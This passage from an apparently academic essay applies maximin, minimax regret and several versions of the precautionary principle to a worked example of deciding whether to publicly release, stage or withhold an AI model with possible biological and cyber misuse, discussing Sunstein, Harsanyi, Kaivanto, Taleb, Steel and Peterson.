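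100(1 − q) − 100,000q = 100 − 100,100q.

This exceeds 10 when *q* is below about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. At one in ten million, Chicago scores 99.99. Someone following maximin chooses Chicago only if *q* is exactly zero. Harsanyi says this violates continuity, the requirement that an arbitrarily small change in a probability should not by itself overturn a decision. He adds that anyone who followed the rule in daily life could never cross a street.

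The same thing would happen in the release example if further testing reduced the probability of state A to one in 10,000. The expected value of public release would rise to 39.986, but a developer using maximin would still withhold. Only evidence that ruled out state A altogether could change that decision.

Rawls accepted that the rule has this weakness and gave an example. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 1,000, maximin favours getting 0.001 or 1 over getting 0 or 1,000, to guarantee a thousandth of a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this could be sensible if one needed the thousandth to stay alive. That is true, but only because the difference between 0 and 0.001 would then be enormous, so the case would meet Rawls's condition about intolerable outcomes.

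Harsanyi also claims that wherever maximin leads to reasonable decisions, maximising expected utility leads to decisions that are about as good. The release table gives this some support. On Harsanyi's approach, a person with no evidence about the two states would give each a probability of one half. Public release then scores −30, staged release −5 and withholding 0, so withholding is best under both rules. But this result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the analyst splits state B into two states with the same payoffs, state A gets a probability of one third, and staged release scores highest, at 3.3. Harsanyi's method is therefore no less arbitrary than maximin when there is no evidence. His objection is much stronger once there is evidence that *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.30, because a developer using maximin has to ignore that state B is more likely.

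It is possible to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes starting from an option's worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. For a cautious person, that function might be the square. At *p* = 0.175 the chance of the better state is 0.825, whose square is about 0.68, and the scores are:

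- public release: −100 + 0.68 × 140 ≈ −4.7
- staged release: −30 + 0.68 × 50 ≈ 4.0
- withholding: 0

This cautious developer stages the release but would release the model publicly if the danger became small enough, so Harsanyi's complaint about continuity does not apply. Buchak also argues that if we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should presume that they give worse outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. A developer rarely knows how the people exposed to a release feel about risk, so this is a reason for caution on their behalf. But the method still needs a single value for *p*, which the evidence doesn't provide.

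### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin under Knightian uncertainty against four objections, starting with the one he finds weakest. Critics call the argument trivial because nobody needs a theory to recommend a precaution that costs almost nothing and might prevent a catastrophe. Sunstein agrees about such cases, but in most real disputes the precaution is expensive. He concludes that Rawls's condition, that the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, is too strict to be much use to regulators. Gardiner disagrees, because even an expensive precaution may not require giving up anything important.

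Many economists object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. For example, maximin would choose an option whose outcomes are all very bad but slightly short of disaster over one with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and otherwise great wealth, which would be absurd. Sunstein replies that the example depends on known probabilities, while maximin is for cases without them. He concedes that the objection has force if people know that the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent. The range in the release example is much higher, but maximin still leaves out the information it contains.

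The third objection is Friedman's denial that true uncertainty exists. Sunstein replies with his point about the Labradors and with the example of an urn that holds 250 balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000, and drawing a green one loses $1,000. We can learn something about a person from whether they agree to draw, but we learn nothing about the urn.

Sunstein finds the last objection the most forceful, that uncertainty without bounds is rare, but replies that the rare cases can be important. The objection seriously limits the use of maximin for AI releases, since developers usually have some test results that at least rule out some possibilities.

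Sunstein recommends comparing what maximin saves with what it gives up, rather than following a fixed rule. If one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6, maximin favours the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but foolish if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. A developer can make the same comparison without knowing any probabilities. Moving from public to staged release gives up 20 in state B and saves 70 in state A. Moving from staged release to withholding gives up another 20 and saves only 30, so the case for staging is much stronger than the case for withholding. However, the developer needs to know how large the payoffs are, not just how they rank.

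When uncertainty is bounded, Sunstein also suggests break-even analysis: finding the point at which a decision would change and checking whether the evidence falls on one side of it. Suppose a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefits might be anything from zero to $900 billion, the method can't settle whether to adopt it.

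In the release example, the developer can reject withholding without a better estimate of *p*, because the break-even point between staged release and withholding, 0.4, lies above the whole range for *p*. More evidence about *p* would help the developer choose between public and staged release, because the break-even point between those two, 2/9, lies inside the range.

Sunstein's last warning is that maximin can misdirect a limited budget. Suppose a society faces 20 hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and another 20 that are very bad and as much as 90 per cent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first group, or even on one hazard in it, and have nothing left for the second. A developer with limited security staff could make the same mistake.

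### Maximin as a basis for AI regulation

The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks AI is a good case for the maximin rule. His paper *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) responds to the computer scientists behind the publication *AI Snake Oil*, who had argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk that have no firm foundation. Tokson points out that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Where a new technology creates a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he argues, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome instead of waiting for better probability estimates. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a longer article by Arbel, Tokson and Albert Lin, proposes licences and official review before release.

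Tokson argues persuasively that a lack of precision is a poor excuse for doing nothing, but his argument for maximin is weaker. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more, and he defends such figures as reasonable estimates that can be built up from the probability of each step towards disaster. If policymakers can rely on those figures, Rawls's condition about missing probabilities does not hold. They also don't need maximin, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify expensive precautions on expected value alone. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its damage to innovation outweighed AI's harms, which someone who strictly followed maximin could not accept.

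He endorsed SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Such requirements sacrifice far less than a ban would, so they come closer to meeting the condition that the chooser care little about the gains given up. A regulator can support them without accepting that every release decision should be based on the worst case.

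Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, partly because regulators who eliminate the worst outcomes may also eliminate "miracles", meaning extraordinarily large benefits whose probability is low or unknown. He suggests that miracles may be the mirror image of worst cases. If the release table had a third state in which public release gained 1,000, because defenders used the model to remove nearly every serious flaw from the software that hospitals and banks depend on, a developer using maximin would still withhold the model. Yet if an unknown probability is no reason to ignore a catastrophe, it seems to be no reason to ignore a benefit of that size.

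Even so, Sunstein does not think the two always cancel out. In his 2024 essay, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

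## Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

Regulators who act against a possible catastrophe before anyone knows its probability usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces it to West Germany in the 1970s, where planners faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea, and notes that more than twenty definitions now exist. The weakest rules out one bad argument, while the strongest forbids any risky activity until somebody proves it harmless. A developer who promises to follow the principle therefore commits to very little unless they specify which version they mean.

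### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Most versions fit a single template, which Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes as a tripod. If an activity threatens a certain kind of harm, and people know a certain amount about the threat, they should take a certain precaution. Gardiner's version, which builds on Rawls's conditions, fills in the template one way, and three official or semi-official texts fill it in differently.

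Governments adopted the standard weak version in the Rio Declaration on the environment. The standard strong version comes from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) contains an intermediate version.

| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
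| Weak (Rio, 1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No full scientific certainty | Do not put off cost-effective measures for that reason |
| Strong (Wingspread, 1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Proportionate (European Union, 2000) | Effects that may breach the level of protection society has chosen | Scientists have identified a danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty | Measures in proportion to that level, reviewed as evidence improves |

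Unlike the Rio text, the Wingspread text does not require that the harm be serious or that anyone consider what the precaution costs. Kaivanto adds that the wording alone does not settle whether precaution is an absolute duty or one aim among several, though the context suggests that the people at the meeting meant an absolute duty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statement also requires decision-makers to include the people who could be affected and examine every alternative, including doing nothing. A developer following this requirement would have to consult the hospitals and volunteer maintainers affected by a release.

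Kaivanto also describes a "super-strong" version. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that nobody should carry out a risky activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Read literally, this requires 100 per cent certainty, a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

The European Commission rejects that standard, because risk can rarely be reduced to zero. It says a total ban is the only possible response in some cases but disproportionate in others. Its guidelines concern the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, so they cover an engineered virus much more clearly than data theft.

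### Three readings of the principle

People also disagree about whether the precautionary principle is a rule for choosing actions, a rule about reasons or a rule about proof. A rule for choosing actions picks out an option or at least excludes some. A rule about reasons excludes certain arguments from the discussion. A rule about proof settles who has to produce evidence and how strong it must be. Whether a given model passes can depend on which kind of rule is applied.

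The Rio text works best as a rule about which reasons can justify a decision. Suppose a developer cites the 2025 laboratory trial, in which models made no significant difference to novices, and argues that its model can be released because uplift is unproven. The weak principle rules out that argument. Another developer puts the probability of state A at 0.175, calculates that public release has the highest expected value, and releases the same model. This developer has not broken the principle, because they relied on an estimate of the harm rather than on the absence of proof.

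The weak version refers to "cost-effective" measures, which Kaivanto takes to mean measures whose benefits exceed their costs. In the release example, staging the release instead of making it public passes that test only if *p*, the probability of state A, is above 2/9. The evidence allows values of *p* both above and below 2/9, so the weak version doesn't settle whether the developer should stage the release.

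The strong version has more effect on the decision, mainly through the burden of proof. Public release and staged release both lead to a loss in state A, so the developer has to make a case for each. Whether the case succeeds depends on the standard of proof, which the Wingspread text does not give:

- If the developer must prove that no harm will occur, no testing is enough, and the model stays withheld indefinitely.
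- If the developer must show that *p* is below 1 per cent, both kinds of release fail, since the evidence puts *p* at 5 per cent or more.
- If the developer must show that release does more good than harm on average for every *p* the evidence allows, public release fails, because it scores −2 at *p* = 0.30. Staged release passes with a score of 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that reversing the burden of proof means demanding absolute certainty. Most defenders have some lower threshold in mind. They also argue that makers who must show their products are safe have a reason to look for dangers, whereas makers whose products count as safe until somebody proves otherwise have a reason not to. This argument is persuasive for AI, because before release only the developer can test the model freely or decide which outsiders may test it.

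But a high standard can amount to a ban. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' odds would need almost 900 people and eight weeks, and by the time the results came in, the developer would probably have a newer model to test.

European law reverses the burden of proof only in some areas. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives must do the scientific work before they can sell their products. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the policy, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger of most other products. The European Commission allows authorities to shift the burden in further cases but refuses to make this a general rule. The principle therefore does not settle whether frontier models should be treated like drugs or like ordinary products, so legislators have to decide.

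The proportionate version gives a definite result in the release example once somebody has chosen a level of protection. If society will accept no loss greater than 50, the result is staged release, the least restrictive option that complies. If the limit is 20, only withholding complies. The European Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political", but at present a company usually makes that choice for everyone else.

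Measures under this version are also provisional. Authorities keep them while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and must support research that could settle the matter. A developer who staged a release on these terms would widen access in response to new evidence about *p*, not on a fixed schedule. The European Commission, citing European courts, adds that public health should count for more than economic considerations. That helps with a biology model whose benefits are mostly commercial, but it gives little guidance on a model that finds software flaws, because either releasing or withholding such a model can harm hospitals.

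### Why the strong version is not maximin

In the release table, a developer using maximin withholds the model, and so does one who follows the strong principle with a demanding standard of proof. The two rules still differ in several ways.

Evidence can change the decision under the strong principle. If testing lowered *p* to one in 10,000, a developer who had to show that it was below 1 per cent could release the model. A developer using maximin would still withhold it, which is the kind of result Harsanyi objected to.

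The rules also treat inaction differently. Suppose that in state B attackers who already have other tools will do damage of 150 if defenders lack the model. Counting that damage directly, instead of measuring everything relative to withholding, gives these payoffs:

| Option | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | −100 | −110 |
| Staged release | −30 | −130 |
| Withholding | 0 | −150 |

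The differences between the options are the same as before, but maximin now favours public release, whose worst outcome is −110. Under the Wingspread text, the person who proposes an activity, here releasing the model, still bears the burden of proof. The strong principle can thus protect the status quo even when the status quo has the worst possible outcome, which seems to me the less attractive of the two results.

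Steel points out that some writers base the principle on a different rule, minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Sven Ove Hansson that shows how this rule differs from maximin. A lake is dying, and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The lake's death counts as −12 and the additive's effect on animals that drink the water as −5.

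If people add the chemical and it fails, the total is −17, whereas doing nothing can't turn out worse than −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. But doing nothing can turn out worse than adding the chemical by as much as 7, while adding it can turn out worse than doing nothing by at most 5, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret. Steel argues that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

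### Precaution against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep the strong version's burden of proof and require near-certainty that the activity is safe. But they apply the principle only to harms that are both systemic, meaning they can spread through a whole connected system, and ruinous, meaning nobody can ever recover from them. Human extinction is the clearest case. For local or recoverable harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which precaution is one consideration among others.

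Taleb and colleagues argue mainly that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but the same reasoning will justify taking the next such risk too. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* exposures is 1 − 0.9999^*n*. That is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures and 63 per cent after 10,000, and it approaches certainty as exposures continue. They also argue that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit.

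The argument from repetition is relevant to AI because many developers release models every year and none of them is responsible for the combined risk. But it assumes that the risk per release stays above some minimum. If the first release carried a risk of one in 10,000 and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the combined risk would never exceed two in 10,000. More capable models could raise the risk per release, and better defences could lower it. The argument from infinite harm is weaker. If withholding a model also carried a tiny chance of ruin, perhaps because scientists lacked a tool they needed to stop a pandemic, both options would have infinite expected harm and the argument would give no reason to prefer either.

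Biological misuse meets these criteria only in its most extreme form. Poisoning a building would not qualify. A virus spreads by itself, and Taleb and colleagues list pandemics among the events in which a single case can outweigh all the others combined. But humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far, so an engineered one would have to be far worse than any of them to count as ruin.

Most cyberattacks are local, and their victims recover. Some could spread widely because many organisations run the same software, as losses spread between banks in 2008. Even then, engineers could restore systems from backups or rebuild them. An attack that set off a nuclear war would be an exception, but that is a reason to protect the weapons rather than to restrict every tool that finds software flaws. Cyber misuse can therefore be systemic without being ruinous, so ordinary risk management is the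 right way to handle it. Taleb and colleagues conclude much the same about nuclear energy, whose possible harm they consider comparatively limited and well understood.

The restricted principle is severe for a model that might help somebody build an extinction-level pathogen. It requires near-certainty of safety, and the 2025 trial did not rule out that models more than double a novice's chance of success. But the developer might not have to withhold the whole model. Taleb and colleagues also accept changing an option so that it can no longer lead to ruin, and a filter or a gap in the training data could do this if it were reliable enough.

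### False alarms and misses

When ruin is not at stake, Kaivanto turns the weak principle into a comparison of two mistakes. A false alarm is restricting a model that would have done more good than harm, and a miss is releasing one that does more harm than good. The method comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about when to act on unreliable evidence.

A developer tests the model, gets a score, and restricts the model if the score is above a threshold. Harmful models tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Let harmless models average 0 and harmful ones average *d*, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so that *d* measures how well the test tells them apart. If the scores follow bell curves, the threshold that keeps the expected cost of mistakes lowest is

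x* = ln(R)/d + d/2,

where

R = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss].

The threshold falls, and the developer acts on weaker evidence, when harmful models are common or misses are expensive.

Suppose a developer is choosing between withholding a model and releasing it publicly, with *p* again equal to 0.175 and *d* equal to 1. Withholding a harmless model forgoes a benefit of 40, and releasing a harmful one causes a loss of 100. R is then 4.71 × 0.4, or about 1.89, and the threshold is 1.13. A developer who uses this threshold withholds 45 per cent of harmful models and 13 per cent of harmless ones.

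For the choice between staged and public release, a false alarm loses only 20 and a miss loses 70. The threshold drops to 0.80, so justifying staging takes weaker evidence than justifying withholding. This illustrates one of Kaivanto's main points, that we have to specify a precaution before we can say whether it is warranted.

When a miss is harmful enough, the threshold falls so low that practically any score would exceed it. Waiting for the test is then pointless, and Kaivanto identifies this "red light" with the weak principle's instruction not to postpone action. When false alarms are harmful enough, the threshold is so high that practically no score would reach it, which gives a "green light". An amber "wait-and-monitor" range lies between the two, where the decision should depend on the test result.

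The amber range can be very wide. Suppose the light is red when at least 99 per cent of harmless models would score above the threshold, and green when at least 99 per cent of harmful models would score below it. If the gain from releasing a harmless model is still 40, the developer should release without waiting when the possible loss is below about 11, and withhold without waiting when it is above about 3,200. Any loss in between is amber, including the 100 in the example.

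The range shrinks when the test is poor, because waiting for an uninformative result achieves little. At *d* = 0.2 it runs only from 116 to 306. Kaivanto uses this to explain why debates about AI become polarised. People who don't trust the science at all behave as if *d* were zero, so they see no amber range, and each group acts on its own view of which mistake is worse.

A miss is worse when it can't be reversed. A developer who publishes a model's weights today can't use the better test that arrives next year, and Kaivanto includes the value of that lost opportunity in the calculation. Limited trials make a miss less serious. European regulators are setting up "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products briefly and on a small scale, so that mistakes do little harm and everyone can learn from them. A staged release resembles a sandbox in this respect.

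Even so, Kaivanto doubts that the method works for general-purpose models. Somebody testing an AI medical device can list its uses and estimate the loss from each mistake. A general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses, and its users include careless people and criminals. People can combine it with other tools, and models that run on private computers cross borders easily. Nobody can list all the possible interventions, let alone estimate the loss from getting each one wrong. Interest groups would also dispute any estimates a regulator proposed.

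This objection is strong against a single calculation for a whole model. It is weaker against narrower decisions, such as whether to block detailed help with building viruses, because the developer can describe what users would lose. The calculation can also be useful when the losses are only roughly known. Suppose the loss in state A could be anything from 33 to 300, a ninefold range like the one from multiplying uncertain estimates of attacks and damage. With *d* = 1, the whole range is amber, so the developer knows that the test is worth waiting for. But the threshold varies from 2.23 at one end of the range to 0.04 at the other, so the developer still wouldn't know what to do if the model scored 1.

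### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds states even outside the treaties that mention it. They combine this principle with states' duty under human rights law to protect life. They find that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's treaty on AI deals directly with the risk of extinction.

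The legal premise has some official support. In 2000, the European Commission was already describing precaution as a full-fledged general principle of international law. But the Commission was also defending its own trade policy, and other governments have resisted the idea. The United States has objected in negotiations to the word "principle" because courts can enforce a legal principle. The Rio text uses the term precautionary "approach". Druzin and colleagues themselves acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

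That uncertainty matters because weak and strong versions create very different duties. Druzin and colleagues sometimes describe the principle as a rule against postponing preventive measures, which is close to Rio, and sometimes as a call for "extreme caution", which is closer to Wingspread. Governments have repeatedly accepted the Rio wording, for instance in the 1992 climate convention. If a precautionary duty regarding AI exists, it is therefore probably the weak one. A state would breach it by refusing to act until the danger was proven, but could satisfy it with testing requirements or rules on staged access.

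The argument also concerns extinction caused by AI itself, not by people who misuse it, and it applies to states rather than companies. It extends fairly naturally to engineered pandemics, which threaten life on a similar scale. It is harder to apply to models that find software flaws, because withholding them can cause deaths too.

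## Whether the precautionary principle is incoherent or paralysing

Restrictions can endanger people too, so a government that applied the strong precautionary principle to its own rules might have to withdraw them. Some critics conclude that the principle is paralysing, meaning that it forbids every available option. Others say it is incoherent, meaning that it is inconsistent with other basic requirements of sensible choice. A version of the principle can avoid one of these problems and still have the other, because paralysis depends on the dangers of each option, while coherence is a matter of logic.

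### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers a version under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He made the same case in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong principle forbids any option that carries a possible serious harm.
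2. Every option, including doing nothing, carries a possible serious harm.
3. The strong principle therefore forbids every option.

Sunstein supports the second premise with examples. A regulator that demands long testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but keeps good ones from people who need them. Regulation can also create new dangers. In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers dug wells, which had worse water.

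The argument applies to a model that finds software flaws. If the developer releases it, an amateur could use it to shut down a hospital. If the developer withholds it, the hospital's software may keep a flaw that a more skilled attacker finds by other means. If the developer stages the release, some defenders have to wait, and one of the users selected to go first might leak access. All three options could lead to serious harm, so the strong principle forbids all three, yet the developer has to choose one.

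Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is safe until humans interfere. A developer could easily overlook the risks of withholding a model in the same way. An attack carried out with the model would be in the news, but nobody can identify a hospital that would have avoided an attack if defenders had used the model to patch its software earlier.

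In *A Concluding Note* (2005), the last chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein calls the principle "literally incoherent" because regulation can also create risks. This is the same objection as the charge of paralysis, and it applies only to strong versions of the principle. He regards the weak version as a truism, though a useful one when companies demand proof of harm before accepting any rule.

### Manson's catastrophe argument

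A defender could try to avoid paralysis by applying the principle only to catastrophes, since few options seem to risk one. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that this fails if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle, because the precaution might cause a catastrophe too. In his example, drastic cuts in carbon emissions might lead to economic collapse, then unrest, and finally nuclear war. Manson compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God to avoid a possible infinite loss. The wager gives no guidance once we also consider a possible god who punishes believers.

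It's easy to imagine a catastrophe resulting from either releasing or withholding a model. Terrorists might use a released model to find flaws in the power grid and black out a continent for a winter. If the developer withholds the model, those flaws might go unrepaired, and a hostile state might find them with its own model and cause the same blackout. Because both outcomes are possible, the precautionary principle would require the developer both to withhold the model and to release it.

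Manson's argument relies on counting catastrophes that are merely possible, whereas Sunstein assumes, to avoid absurdity, that a risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility before it counts. A plausibility threshold therefore answers Manson's argument much better than it answers Sunstein's, because the danger of leaving hospital software unrepaired is plausible enough to count.

### The burden of proof as a way out

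Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a rule that shifts the burden of proof about safety to firms, which must research the dangers of what they sell. On this reading, a developer has to prove safety only if it wants to release a model. The principle then leads to a definite decision, which is to withhold the model until the evidence is good enough.

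Placing the burden of proof on an activity's proponent avoids paralysis by making inaction the default, however bad inaction may be. The default is also unclear once a government is involved, because an order that forbids a release is an activity too, and the government is its proponent. If officials must show that the order will not leave hospitals exposed to attack, they may be as unable to meet the burden as the developer is.

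### Steel's two requirements

Steel replies to the paralysis charge that critics leave the principle's terms too vague. Anyone applying it must first specify how serious a harm must be and how much evidence is enough, and must then judge the precaution by the same standard. If the precaution fails, that version of the principle can't be used to recommend it. Steel calls this requirement consistency. His second requirement, efficiency, is that among the precautions that pass, people should choose the one with the fewest bad side effects. Both are part of what he calls proportionality. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, sums up consistency as the rule that the cure should not be worse than the disease.

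The requirements work well for dangerous biology. Suppose the harm to be avoided is a pandemic, and the evidence required is a known way of causing one, together with test results that cannot rule out meaningful help to novices. Releasing a model without safeguards fails this standard. Blocking detailed instructions for building viruses passes, because nobody has described a comparable way for the block to cause a pandemic. Withholding the whole model might also pass, but it would deprive researchers of much more, so the block is more efficient.

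Specifying the harm and the evidence needed, and requiring consistency, helps less with a model that finds software flaws. Suppose the harm is an attack that closes hospitals, and the evidence needed is a method that attackers or testers have already shown to work. The principle rules out release, because models have taken over simulated company networks in tests, though nobody was defending those networks. It also rules out withholding, because criminals were exploiting unpatched flaws long before these models existed. The consistency requirement then prevents the principle from recommending withholding, so the developer gets no recommendation. That is better than a contradiction, but it doesn't help the developer decide.

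The developer could change the standard until only one option failed, for instance by counting only attacks that disable a national power grid. But a developer free to adjust the standard can probably find one that supports whatever it already wanted to do. Steel's requirements therefore constrain a developer only if somebody sets the standard before seeing which option that standard supports.

### Thresholds of plausibility

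Defenders of precaution widely agree that people should ignore dangers that are far-fetched enough. Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes is one version of this idea. Another is the *de minimis* principle, named after a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (Carter and Peterson, 2014) gives the example of a food additive with a 1-in-19-billion lifetime risk of causing cancer. Without a threshold below which risks can be ignored, even that risk would call for precautions.

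Many defenders also hold that the worse a possible harm is, the less evidence should be needed to justify a precaution. By itself, this would let anyone justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Hopster's solution is to apply the threshold before considering how bad the harm would be. Conspiracy theorists claim that 5G telephone networks have terrible health effects, but these claims have no credible scientific basis, so they fail the threshold however severe the alleged effects are. Manson's scenario in which emission cuts lead to nuclear war could fail for the same reason.

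Carter and Peterson ask whose view should decide how bad a danger is once it passes the threshold. In 2012 builders in Texas halted a $15 million highway project for several weeks because a spider believed extinct turned up on the site. Environmentalists and construction workers disagreed profoundly about how much its extinction would matter. If any one person's view were enough, almost every danger would count as severe. Averaging everybody's views would not help much either, because developers have an interest in calling damage small and campaigners in calling it large, whatever the facts. An AI company whose revenue depends on a release also has an interest in calling the damage small.

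Carter and Peterson's other puzzle concerns the threshold itself. Suppose scientists estimate that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that their estimate is right. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion, so poor evidence makes the substance look safer, which is absurd. Setting a separate minimum for confidence doesn't work well either. A danger estimated at just under the threshold would be ignored if confidence in the estimate barely met the minimum, while a far smaller danger would still count if confidence in it fell just short.

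The multiplication goes wrong because it leaves out the 99 per cent chance that the estimate is mistaken. Suppose that the true risk in that case is one in 10,000. The overall probability is then

0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000099,

or about one in 10,100. This is roughly 99,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The puzzle about combining the two probabilities largely disappears, but the calculation now needs a figure for the risk if the experts are wrong, which is usually what nobody knows.

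So a threshold requires some of the probability estimates that the principle was meant to do without. It requires less than an expected value calculation does, because the developer only has to judge whether the probability of the danger is above or below the threshold. In the release example, the evidence puts the probability of state A between 5 and 30 per cent, which is above any threshold that a defender of precaution is likely to set. For an engineered pandemic, reasonable estimates might fall on both sides of the threshold, and the developer would then need a better estimate.

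One alternative is to require a scientifically plausible mechanism instead of a probability. Experts can often judge whether they understand how an activity would cause a disaster without estimating how likely it is. This test excludes the 5G scare and would still require safeguards for a biology model. But the dangers of releasing a flaw-finding model and the dangers of withholding it both pass the test. With a threshold and Steel's requirements, the principle still rules out some reckless releases, but it often doesn't settle the choice between two plausibly dangerous options.

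### Putting catastrophe first

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, also philosophers, offer a way to choose when every option carries some risk of catastrophe. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) describes their model as requiring a person to avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected utility second. Such models use lexical utilities, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing the second letters only when the first letters are the same. In a simple version, each option gets one score for its chance of catastrophe and another for the expected value of everything else. The second score matters only when options have equal chances of catastrophe.

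Suppose a flaw-finding model would bring a 0.10 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack if released and a 0.12 per cent chance if withheld. Under the rule, the developer would release it, because release carries the lower chance of catastrophe. If the figures were reversed, the developer would withhold it. If neither option could lead to catastrophe, the developer would compare expected values. The rule therefore avoids paralysis whenever the developer can compare the chances of catastrophe.

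But a tiny difference in those chances can outweigh any ordinary benefit. If release raised the chance of catastrophe from 0.1000 to 0.1001 per cent, the developer would have to withhold the model even if releasing it would prevent thousands of ordinary attacks. Harsanyi objected to maximin for similar reasons. The obvious fix is to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe, but this leads to the charge of incoherence.

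### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two theorems intended to show that the precautionary principle cannot serve as a rule for choosing actions. He assumed that people can compare how likely outcomes are without giving numbers, and that some outcomes are bad enough to count as catastrophic. The more powerful theorem concerns four conditions:

- **Precaution:** if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither chance is negligible, prefer the safer option.
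- **Trade-offs:** some non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe can be exactly offset by better prospects among the ordinary outcomes.
- **Dominance:** if one option does at least as well as another in every state, do not prefer the other.
- **Ordering:** preferences cover every pair of options and are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four. He considered the last three reasonable and therefore rejected the first.

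Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the trade-off condition with a gamble that pays 10, 5, −5 or −10, each with a probability of 25 per cent. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the best payoff to the second best lowers the average payoff by 0.5, and moving ten from the worst to the second worst raises it by 0.5, so the two changes cancel out.

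The table uses invented figures to show how this conflicts with precaution. Here, "sufficiently more likely" means at least one percentage point more likely.

| Option | Catastrophe | Small benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 1.0% | 89.0% | 10% |
| Wider release | 1.6% | 58.4% | 40% |
| Public release | 2.2% | 27.8% | 70% |

Suppose a developer thinks that the much better chance of a large benefit from public release exactly makes up for its extra 1.2 points of risk compared with limited release. The two options are then equally good. But under the precaution condition, limited release is better, because a 1.2-point difference in risk is large enough for the condition to apply.

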